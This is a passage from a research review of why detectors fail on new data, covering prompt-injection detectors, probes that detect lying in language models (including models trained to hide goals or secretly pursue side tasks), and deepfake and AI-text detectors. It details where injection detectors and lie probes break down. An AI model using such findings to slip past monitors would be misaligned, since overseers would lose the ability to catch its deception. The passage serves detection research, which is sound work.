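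A feature can also have low retention because it detects real evidence of an attack that only one dataset provides. Six of the shortcut features depend on Mosscap, a collection of 10,000 attempts to make a language model reveal a password. Apart from 114 prompts in the merged dataset, no other source has attacks of this kind, so a feature that recognises attempts to extract a secret would lose its weight when Mosscap is missing. But every Mosscap prompt also comes with the same system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), which contains the same password. A feature that recognises this fixed text would lose its weight too, so the formula can't be used to distinguish it from one that recognises the attack.

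Deleting all 14 features from the probe changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, evidently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

Another test trained a classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from, much as the networks described earlier identify an image's dataset. It was right for 96.6% of prompts using the sparse features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Judging by the size and composition of the 17 datasets, a detector that used only each prompt's source, and always gave that source's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

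### Seven repairs that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources, and measured how each changed the result on left-out datasets:

- Adversarial training, which penalises a network for features that reveal the dataset, gained 0.4 points on average, with large swings for single datasets.
- Giving smaller datasets more weight, by either of two formulas, lost 0.5 to 1.0 points.
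- Balancing the categories of attack lost 0.8 points, and balancing the two classes changed nothing.
- Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma gained 0.7 points.
- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset lost 1.75 points.

Removing 16 random directions instead lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to detect attacks. Removing those directions raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of injected e-mails, by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Fomin concludes that signs of the dataset and signs of an attack partly overlap in the activations.

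Some overlap would exist even if the probe had learned no shortcuts. When most datasets contain only one class, whether a prompt is malicious is one of the best clues to its source, so a classifier trained to identify the dataset will learn to use it. Removing what that classifier learned therefore also removes some evidence of an attack. Collecting harmless and malicious prompts from the same sources would avoid this problem, but reweighting the existing prompts cannot.

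### Missing sources or missing attacks

A left-out dataset may be hard because it contains a kind of attack that the other datasets lack, in which case a low score need not involve any shortcut. To check this, Fomin also left out whole categories of prompts. These are the accuracies on Llama:

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
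| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in external material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Having another dataset of the same category in training helped a lot with harmful requests but made almost no difference for jailbreaks and injections. The probe therefore learned little from one set of jailbreaks that applied to another, even though the category was not new to it. This counts against the simplest form of the objection. But the categories are broad, and the injection datasets include e-mails, program code and the output of software tools, so each dataset may still contain attacks unlike any in the others.

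Template-based prompts make the two explanations especially hard to separate. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% on a test with three attack types withheld from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as some training prompt. The drop in accuracy may be due to the unfamiliar attacks, the loss of these repeated openings, or both.

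The Enron e-mails give clearer evidence. The probe flagged 0.8% of those in the test set when its training data included other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when it included none. Enron contains no attacks, so a missing type of attack cannot explain the increase, but the test itself may have caused part of it. Without Enron, most of the remaining e-mails in the training data probably come from LLMail, which is entirely malicious, and from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in e-mails, tables and code that is 95% malicious. Leaving out Enron thus creates an association between e-mails and attacks that would not be there if the detector were trained on all the datasets. A leave-one-dataset-out result can therefore make the final detector look worse than it is.

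Single-class datasets are also only part of the explanation. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets when each was left out of training (excluding BIPIA, which is nearly all malicious). A mixed dataset can have its own artefacts, such as templates that its makers used for only one class.

### Testing finished detectors on new material

Someone choosing among released detectors usually can't retrain them with a source left out. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, instead built new test material for 15 of them. It comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do simulated office, travel and banking tasks:

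1. AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls without any language model and recorded what the tools returned. Nobody had planted anything, so every output was harmless.
2. Liu placed an attack in the simulated data and ran the same calls again.
3. If an output differed from its clean version, Liu labelled it as injected, and otherwise as harmless.

With three attack templates, this gave 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs from the same tasks and in the same format, so a detector can no longer infer the class from the source. The two sets are not fully matched, because the harmless outputs are those that the attack did not reach. For example, short confirmation messages may always be harmless and calendar entries always injected, which would favour a detector that happened to give longer records higher scores.

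Liu built a similar set from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and also tested the detectors on BIPIA. The table shows the share of injections that five of the detectors caught when the threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms on the same set. The last column shows the share of clean AgentDojo outputs that each detector flagged at its default threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | False alarms |
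|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |

Across all 15, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.01). Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28, which could be chance. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared simpler models in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* and also found that the best detector changed from one test set to another.

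PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for the test material. The data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean e-mails, but none of the attacks in BIPIA's test half. Testing on only those unseen attacks lowered PIGuard's detection rate only slightly, from 97.9% to 95.1%, so it had not just memorised attack strings. But the same people made both halves and inserted the attacks in the same way into the same kinds of text, so this test is close to a random split.

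Liu found that the same training data includes 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks used for the τ-bench set, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of these attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Having seen an attack's wording in training apparently did not help when the surrounding text was of a new kind. By contrast, Horizon-Labs, which was trained on injections inside documents and tool responses, led on both agent benchmarks even though Liu found no copies of the test attacks in five of the public datasets used to train it.

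Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The PIGuard comparison supports this well, although it includes only nine unseen attacks. The comparison between detectors is weaker evidence, because only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough of their training data to check, and those two differ in many other ways. The searches also find only exact copies, so they would miss paraphrases.

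False alarms were more consistent than detection. Detectors' false-alarm rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench had a correlation of 0.67, but false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool outputs. One ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of web pages, 30.1% of clean AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of clean τ-bench outputs. An agent that stopped whenever PIGuard flagged something would fail 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. In one of these tasks, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a new password.

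Formatting causes many of these false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from the records, leaving only their contents, PIGuard's false positive rate on the matched set fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Its detection rate stayed at 73% to 74%.

The field names had therefore caused false alarms without helping PIGuard find attacks. They were not its only problem, since it still caught only 3.0% of the injections with the threshold set for 1% false alarms.

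### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

PIGuard is the later name of a detector whose developers had set out to reduce false alarms. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, noticed that existing detectors flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "ignore", which is common in attacks. To measure this, they built a test set called NotInject:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks.
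2. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that have no particular link to attacks, which left 113.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one of these trigger words, a third with two and a third with three. People then checked the sentences.

Four open detectors classified fewer than 60% of the sentences in NotInject correctly. Li and Liu describe this as close to random guessing, but 50% has no special meaning here because every sentence is harmless, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Two other systems that did well on NotInject were weaker at finding attacks, so the score is informative only alongside the detector's detection rate for attacks.

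Attackers actually use trigger words, so these words are not a dataset artefact in the way that file formats are. They become a shortcut when harmless training prompts rarely contain them, because the detector can then do well in training without learning how attacks use them.

To reduce their detector's bias, Li and Liu first tested it on each item in its vocabulary separately. No single word is an attack, so any word the detector flagged showed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using combinations of the flagged words, added these to the training data and retrained the detector. The new version averaged over 83% accuracy across harmless prompts, attacks and NotInject, well ahead of the best earlier open detector.

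PIGuard's training data included no NotInject sentences, but the test is not fully independent, because the same language model wrote both the extra training texts and NotInject, with the same prompt and the same pattern of one, two or three words. The detector may partly have learned that sentences in this style are harmless. Liu's results for PIGuard on tool outputs fit this suspicion, since the extra texts should have helped there too if they had taught it to judge words in context.

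Newer detectors do much better on NotInject, though some still produce more false positives when a sentence contains more trigger words. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a detector called Granite wrongly flagged 2 of 113 sentences with one trigger word (1.77%) and 12 of 113 with three (10.62%). Two others flagged none.

### Lie detectors and role-play

A lie detector has a similar problem if its training examples of lying share something besides the lie. Researchers often produce these examples by instructing a language model to be dishonest, so the instruction alone separates the lies from the honest answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, one in two versions, on answers that three language models gave while playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

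The dataset has 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, correctly as an ordinary assistant and incorrectly in character. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They accept that role-play is not a clear case of deception, but argue that users may see the same false content either way.

In this first version of the test, the system prompt reveals the label, because only the false answers follow an instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore made a second version that places both answers after the same character prompt. They also built three smaller sets in which the truth conflicts with another property. In one, the system prompt contains an instruction to give a number in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the false answer is in square ones, so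 only the false answer follows the instruction.

These are AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where values below 0.5 mean that false answers tend to look more truthful than true ones:

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
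| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Paired true and false answers (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes that scored well on the first version fell below chance when the prompts were the same. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so moving an answer to a different prompt does not in itself cause the drop. The DolusChat probe's score barely changed between the first two columns, as expected, because true and false answers follow identical prompts in its training data.

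All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the bracket test, and the exception often gives reversed results. The low-scoring probes may still use truth as a cue, because a detector that uses two cues can fall far below chance when the stronger one is reversed, as in the two-cue example.

The researchers attribute the reversal to an association between truth and obedience in the training data. That fits most of the probes, but not the original version of the probe trained on facts, which scored 0.070 after training on statements without instructions. The language model may represent a wrongly formatted answer as a kind of error, similar to a false answer.

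For the new probe, the researchers took the training data of the fact-based probe and added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. They included both a true and a false reply to each question, labelled by whether the reply was true. A version that differed from the old probe only in these additions scored 0.975 with the same character prompt, up from 0.885, and 1.000 on the bracket test, up from 0.105. The improvement therefore came from breaking the association in the training data. The perfect score on the bracket test is less impressive because the new questions train the probe on the same conflict that the test contains.

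A probe can also pass such tests and still rely on a shortcut. On another language model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three datasets that set truth against another property, but 0.171 with the same character prompt. It must have responded to some cue that nobody has identified.

### Different kinds of lie

Instructed lies are much easier to detect than those a model tells unprompted. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for lies that followed an added instruction and 0.53 to 0.72 for lies without one. Unprompted lies made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers from the smaller of its two models and 122 of the 2,928 from the larger, so they would hardly affect an overall score.

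*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together, and tested them on four sets from the Liars' Bench benchmark. On one set, in which a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous, a logistic probe had an AUROC of about 0.14. Its scores separated these lies from honest answers, but in the wrong direction, usually rating the lies as more honest. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. A simpler possibility is that the denials resemble polite refusals, which the probe scores as honest.

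When they trained and tested a probe on different halves of that set, its AUROC was about 0.95, and on two of the other sets it was 1.00. They treat this as the best that any probe could achieve. But we would expect the same result from a probe that had learned the set's artefacts, so it doesn't prove that the activations contain a clear sign of lying.

The labels are uncertain as well, because nobody can directly observe what a language model believes. *Did you lie?* (2026), which introduced the probe of that name, found wrong labels in another part of Liars' Bench, where models answer under pressure from a harmful request. It also gives reasons to doubt that models trained to keep a secret hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about. Systematic labelling errors could explain an AUROC of 0.14, but random ones could not, because they would pull it towards 0.5.

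### Specialised probes or broader training

One response to these failures is to build a separate probe for each kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple facts after either an honest or a deceptive system prompt, and varied the prompts' wording. On ten test sets, a standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each set gave 0.797. On one set of lies under pressure, the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

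The researchers chose the specialised probes by their results on the test sets. Picking the highest of many scores raises the average even if no probe is better suited, so the gain of 0.108 is an upper estimate. They report that specialised probes also often beat the standard one on synthetic data when the kind of lie was known beforehand, a setting closer to real use.

In their experiments, the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in results, far more than the facts or the layer of the network. They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But the prompt was the only difference between the classes in training, so the probes could equally have learned to recognise the instruction.

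Moustafa and colleagues also favour specialised probes, because training on all three kinds of lie together was not best on any test set. However, their mixture came from a sample of only 1,000 examples, and they did not test the differences for statistical significance.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the case for broader training. They assembled 163,016 conversations in 28 families, most of which end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and the dataset includes all four combinations. Neither a false first answer nor the word "yes" is therefore enough to tell whether the final reply is a lie. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for conversation length and number of messages.

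The probes kept getting better at recognising when an AI agent was secretly pursuing a side task, a situation absent from the training data, as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 conversations. But training sets of every size drew equally from all 28 families, so the improvement came from more examples rather than more kinds of lie.

They also tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For each model, the probe had to separate false denials of its own goal from true denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. Seven of the models came from *Did you lie?*, whose own probes had been ineffective on them. But the new probes differ in design as well as in training data. The language model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to the follow-up question also did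 about as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against their 90.8%.

The two camps have mostly tested different setups. The evidence for specialised probes comes from simple linear probes with small training sets, while the evidence for broad training comes from larger probes with more than a hundred times as much data. Broad training looks more promising because a specialised probe requires someone to know in advance which kind of lie to expect. Its promise depends on the training data separating lying from the instructions and phrasing that usually accompany it, as von Klinski and colleagues' question pairs do on a small scale. A direct test would keep the number of conversations fixed, vary the number of families, and measure the results on families left out of training.

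## Testing on generators that came later

A detector's designers may have had a dataset in mind when they chose the network and its settings, even if they left that dataset out of training. A stricter test than holding out a dataset is to use fakes that did not exist when training ended. Researchers freeze the detector, run it on output from generators newer than its training data and on genuine files of the same kind, and compare the result with its benchmark score.

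Testing a detector on generators that came later is the design closest to real use, because people often have to check a new fake with an older detector. A high score is reassuring as long as the new collection does not share an artefact with the old one. A low score is harder to interpret, because the subjects, the channel and the source of the genuine files have usually changed along with the generator.

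### Speech found online in 2022

Müller and colleagues built In-the-Wild by cutting fakes from 219 recordings whose makers openly advertised them as deepfakes. The speakers talk absurdly and out of character (in one, Donald Trump reads *Star Wars*), so the labels are easy to verify. They then looked for genuine recordings of the same people that were similar to the fakes in style, mood and level of background noise.

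Of twelve network designs trained on ASVspoof 2019, RawGAT-ST did best on that benchmark, with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.2%, but its EER on In-the-Wild was 37.2%. Across all the detectors that received whole clips, the average EER rose from 9.9% on ASVspoof 2019 to 60.1% on In-the-Wild, so many of them tended to label real speech as fake and fake speech as real. The reversed pattern of silences in In-the-Wild may have contributed, but Elabid and Arar's trimming results make it unlikely to be the whole explanation.

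The researchers trained each detector three times from different random starting weights. For one LSTM network, the EER had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points on ASVspoof 2019 but 11.7 on In-the-Wild. The three versions must therefore have learned rather different rules, even though they performed almost identically on the benchmark.

Researchers still use In-the-Wild, and *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) calls it a "realistic proxy for deployment conditions". But its fakes are old for a detector built in 2026. Testing on it can still check whether the detector relies on ASVspoof's artefacts, but a good result is weak evidence of how well the detector catches fakes from current voice generators.

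### Media that people doubted in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to images and video. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly machine-made. The files came from social media and users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, and cover 52 languages.

They tested public detectors without changing them, then trained the same detectors further on 60% of the new files and tested them on the other 40%. These are the AUROCs:

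| Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 96% | 63% | 82% |
| FTCN (video) | 87% | 50% | 71% |
| Styleflow (video) | 95% | 51% | 56% |
| AASIST (speech) | 100% | 43% | 91% |
| RawNet2 (speech) | 99% | 53% | 88% |
| P3 (speech) | 100% | 58% | 92% |
| UFD (images) | 94% | 56% | 56% |
| DistilDIRE (images) | 99% | 52% | 56% |
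| NPR (images) | 98% | 53% | 73% |

The paper summarises the falls in detectors' scores as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, relative to the original scores, but its own results give about 41% for video. Since chance is 50%, a detector that loses about half of a near-perfect score performs about as well as guessing.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned correlations found in academic datasets but not in the new files. That is plausible, but their error analysis points to other causes too. Even after further training, the speech detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which deepfake makers often add, and 7% less accurate on languages other than English. Before further training, two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that looked diffusion-generated. Afterwards the gap was 5%, which suggests that unfamiliar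 generators had caused much of the original gap.

The files are also harder to classify than a random sample from the internet. Users often submitted media because they could not tell whether it was real, so obvious fakes and ordinary genuine recordings are probably rare.

The best commercial detectors had AUROCs of 79% for video, 93% for audio and 90% for images. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. They estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the files. But labellers can agree and still be wrong, and these labellers could search the web for the original recording, which a detector cannot do.

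By July 2026, a system described in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) had reached an AUROC of 91.5% on the images, according to its developers, level with the best commercial detector of 2024. The images were therefore detectable, but this detector is newer than the fakes, so the result does not show how it would perform on generators released after it.

### Generated speakers in DF26

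The most informative recent test on video is from September 2026. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, compared 271 real clips of one person speaking with 2,420 clips from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They built the set as follows:

1. They selected real clips from three public collections, rejecting any with visible text or more than one person. The clips show people talking casually to a camera, making official statements or sitting in a studio.
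2. They cut every clip to five seconds and saved it at the same resolution with the same video codec.
3. A language model, Gemini 2.5, looked at four frames of each real clip and wrote a prompt describing the scene.
4. Each generator received the same prompts. The three open-source generators also made versions that started from the first frame of the real clip.

Matching content and format this way removes many of the cues that could make such a test too easy. The researchers also left out the sound.

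They ran nine public detectors trained on FaceForensics++. For comparison, they used Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of swapped and animated faces. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GenD-CLIP | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| GenD-DINO | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| DFD-HR | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| FSFM | 79.6% | 52.6% |
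| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% |
| ForAda | 75.6% | 56.6% |

The old ranking is a poor guide to the new one, with a rank correlation of only 0.17. DFD-FCG went from first place to eighth. (GenD-PE, which did best on DF26, comes from a team that includes two of DF26's makers.)

The averages hide large differences between generators. The next table gives the AUROCs of four detectors and, in the last column, the share of fakes that people recognised.

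| Generator | GenD-PE | PwTF-DVD | DFD-FCG | Effort | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 66.5% | 34.5% | 20.5% | 13.6% | 76.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 71.0% | 60.4% | 27.4% | 32.3% | 58.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.6% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 21.3% | 47.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 88.3% | 71.6% | 60.3% | 29.0% | 75.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from text | 82.7% | 56.7% | 76.5% | 68.8% | 42.7% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from a frame | 64.8% | 41.9% | 41.1% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
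| Wan 2.2, from text | 58.6% | 92.9% | 58.4% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Wan 2.2, from a frame | 66.1% | 87.7% | 61.3% | 61.7% | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3, from text | 71.4% | 64.0% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 45.4% |
| LTX 2.3, from a frame | 81.5% | 79.5% | 61.1% | 61.6% | 25.2% |

The human results come from 232 sessions with an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session, a volunteer judged 30 silent clips, five real and five fake from each of three datasets. Volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips in DF26, compared with 74.5% and 75.5% in Celeb-DF++.

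The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes, which is better than chance, although Shykula and colleagues describe it as near chance. The volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake, so someone who saw no difference between the classes would also have called about 24% of the fakes fake. With equal numbers of both, their accuracy was about 64%. They were at chance only on LTX 2.3 when it started from a real frame, where they recognised 25.2% of the fakes. GenD-PE had an AUROC of 81.5% on the same generator, so it must have used differences that people could not see. Most of the detectors failed on Grok Imagine, where people did well.

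### How much of the fall comes from shortcuts

The largest difference between FaceForensics++ and DF26 is probably the task. Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ react strongly to blended faces, but DF26 has no blended faces because its clips are entirely generated. A detector that relied on blending would therefore fail on DF26 even if it had learned no dataset artefacts.

Newer generators may also leave weaker traces. To test this, the researchers retrained GenD-PE on the official statements in DF26, using fakes from one open-source generator at a time, and tested it on the other two kinds of clip. All the training fakes started from a real frame. The table gives AUROCs for some of the generators and the mean for all ten rows of the previous table.

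| Training data | Grok | Kling | Veo | Wan 2.6 | HunyuanVideo, from a frame | LTX, from a frame | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 68.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo | 96.8% | 69.9% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 83.2% | 67.0% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 72.3% |

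Training on HunyuanVideo raised the AUROC to at least 93% for three commercial generators the detector had never seen. The detector had only 71 real official statements to train on, so a small amount of suitable data made a large difference. Weak traces therefore cannot explain much of the original failure on those three generators. Weak traces may matter for Kling, where no retrained version did better than the original, but Kling's traces could also differ from those of the other generators.

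Shykula and colleagues attribute much of the original failure to outdated training data. The gains support this, but some of them may come from artefacts of DF26 itself. Most of the real clips had already been compressed by a video platform, and re-saving every file with the same codec does not erase the marks this left. A detector could learn to treat those marks as a sign that a video is real. Marks specific to one source are less of a concern, because 62 of the 71 real training clips come from TalkingCelebs, a collection of public figures, while 192 of the 200 real test clips come from OpenVid.

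Oddly, the detector trained on HunyuanVideo did better on Grok (96.8%) than on new HunyuanVideo clips of the kind it had trained on (83.2%). Clips that start from a real frame inherit its colours, lighting and framing. Clips generated from text alone may differ from real footage in all three, and some of those differences could be incidental.

The strongest sign of a misleading cue is that some scores fall far below chance. Effort's AUROC of 13.6% on Grok means that some feature distinguishes these fakes from the real clips quite reliably, but Effort associates it with the wrong class, much as one version of LCNN did on In-the-Wild. Effort may have learned from FaceForensics++ to classify blurred or uneven faces as fake, and Grok's faces may be cleaner than those in compressed web footage. That cue would still be partly legitimate for detecting face swaps, so even a reversed score does not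 prove reliance on a dataset artefact.

Commercial generators cover only two of the three scenarios, because platform restrictions ruled out fake official statements. This complicates comparisons with open-source generators. Shykula and colleagues report that DFD-FCG and PwTF-DVD, which analyse motion, scored about 22 points lower on commercial generators than on open-source ones, but they warn against reading this as cause and effect. On the two scenarios that both groups cover, GenD-PE performed about equally well, with an average AUROC of 75.6% for commercial generators and 76.3% for open-source ones. The missing fakes also complicate comparisons between scenarios, since PwTF-DVD did best on official statements, the one scenario without commercial fakes.

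An experiment that varied the causes separately could settle more of this:

1. Make four kinds of fake from the same real clips, namely face swaps by an older and a newer method, and fully generated clips by an older and a newer generator.
2. Prepare two versions of the test set. In one, all the files have the same compression history. In the other, only the real clips have been through a video platform.
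3. Run the frozen detectors on everything. Also train a new detector on the matched version, with separate clips for testing.

If the frozen detectors failed equally on older and newer generated clips, the change of task would be the main cause. If even the new detector struggled with the newest fakes, those fakes would probably contain only weak traces of generation. If the frozen detectors' scores changed between the two versions of the test set, compression history would be affecting them. Editing only the real clips would then help to show whether the detectors were using a shortcut or compression had damaged the evidence they need. For now, the change of task looks like the main reason for the fall on DF26. Shortcuts probably contributed too, but their effect has not been measured.

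### Image detectors on current generators

Image detectors show a similar spread. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 public detection methods, without retraining, on images from 291 generators. The best method was 75.0% accurate and the worst 37.5%. Accuracy depended more on how well a detector's training data matched the test data than on its architecture, and images from modern commercial generators were the hardest to detect.

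In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out easy cues before testing. They wrote prompts from real photographs, gave the prompts to 42 generators, and applied the same limits on size, quality and content to the real and generated images. The detector RINE, which has an AUROC of 97.3% on GenImage, scored 54.7% on the hardest part of this collection, and 44.3% after compression, blurring and similar processing of the test images.

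They built the hardest part in steps. First they kept only the images whose subject, composition and quality were about equally common in both classes, which lowered the average AUROC of existing detectors from 82.6% to 80.9%. Keeping only images from the most difficult generators then lowered it to 72.3%. Differences in subject and quality therefore seem to have helped these detectors only a little. However, the matching did not cover faint marks in the pixels, so an artefact like GenImage's difference in compression could still have affected the scores.

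Difficulty also varied much more between generators (by 31 points) than between kinds of content (by 5 points). Generators that were new to a detector were not always hard to detect. For the detectors that Gushchin and colleagues trained on REALIS, Playground v2.5 was one of the easiest generators in the test set, although the training data did not include it.

Some detectors have held up well. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) introduced a detector called FOX in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* and compared it with others on 14 generators absent from its training data. The table shows AUROCs for the four newest generators and the average for all 14.

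| Generator | RINE | SPAI | B-Free | FOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 7 | 63.7% | 83.7% | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.7% | 78.0% | 66.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 29.4% | 63.7% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 33.5% | 60.8% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| All 14 | 63.8% | 81.2% | 93.3% | 97.4% |

B-Free is the more striking case, because it dates from 2024 and its training fakes came from a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. It still scored 96.7% on Nano Banana Pro, so a repaired training set can work on a much later generator. But its scores on the two GPT-Image models show that good results on one new generator don't reliably carry over to another. FOX did well on all four in a test by its own developers. Its average over all 14 generators slightly overstates its performance on new ones, because the set includes older generators such as DALL-E 2.

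How the developers chose FOX's final version may matter as much as its design. They compared two versions saved during training, one chosen by its AUROC on held-out images from the training collection and the other by its results on an outside collection. Both reached an AUROC of 99.9% on the held-out images, but on five generators from GenImage the first reached 95.0% and the second 99.7%.

A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many generated images if its threshold is badly placed. In REALIS, the detector DMID had an AUROC of about 92% on one version of FLUX but caught only 35% of its pictures at the default threshold. Many tests are also limited mainly to photographs and similar pictures. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) added receipts, documents and screenshots made or edited with GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, and found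 that existing detectors did worse on their collection than on older benchmarks.

### Text detectors and imitation

Commercial text detectors did very well in a recent test by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai 495 passages that people wrote before 2022, along with passages from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each topic, a model wrote one passage from a short prompt and another in the style of a particular author, after seeing five samples of that author's work.

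| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, short prompt | AI passages missed, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

The researchers removed titles and headings so that the detectors could not rely on them. Shortening GPT-5.5's overlong passages left those passages ending mid-thought, so the researchers also removed the last sentence from each of the other passages. These precautions make it less likely that formatting explains the detectors' good results.

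The same models wrote both kinds of AI passage on the same topics, so the misses depended on the prompt. A change of style was enough to make the passages harder to detect, especially in scientific writing, where the detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini.

This test used current products rather than frozen detectors. Vendors can update their software without notice and may have trained it on output from these models. The human passages came from well-known writers whose work was freely available online, so some of it may have been in the detectors' training data. If so, the measured false positive rates are lower than ordinary users would see.

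### Public tools and the people who use them

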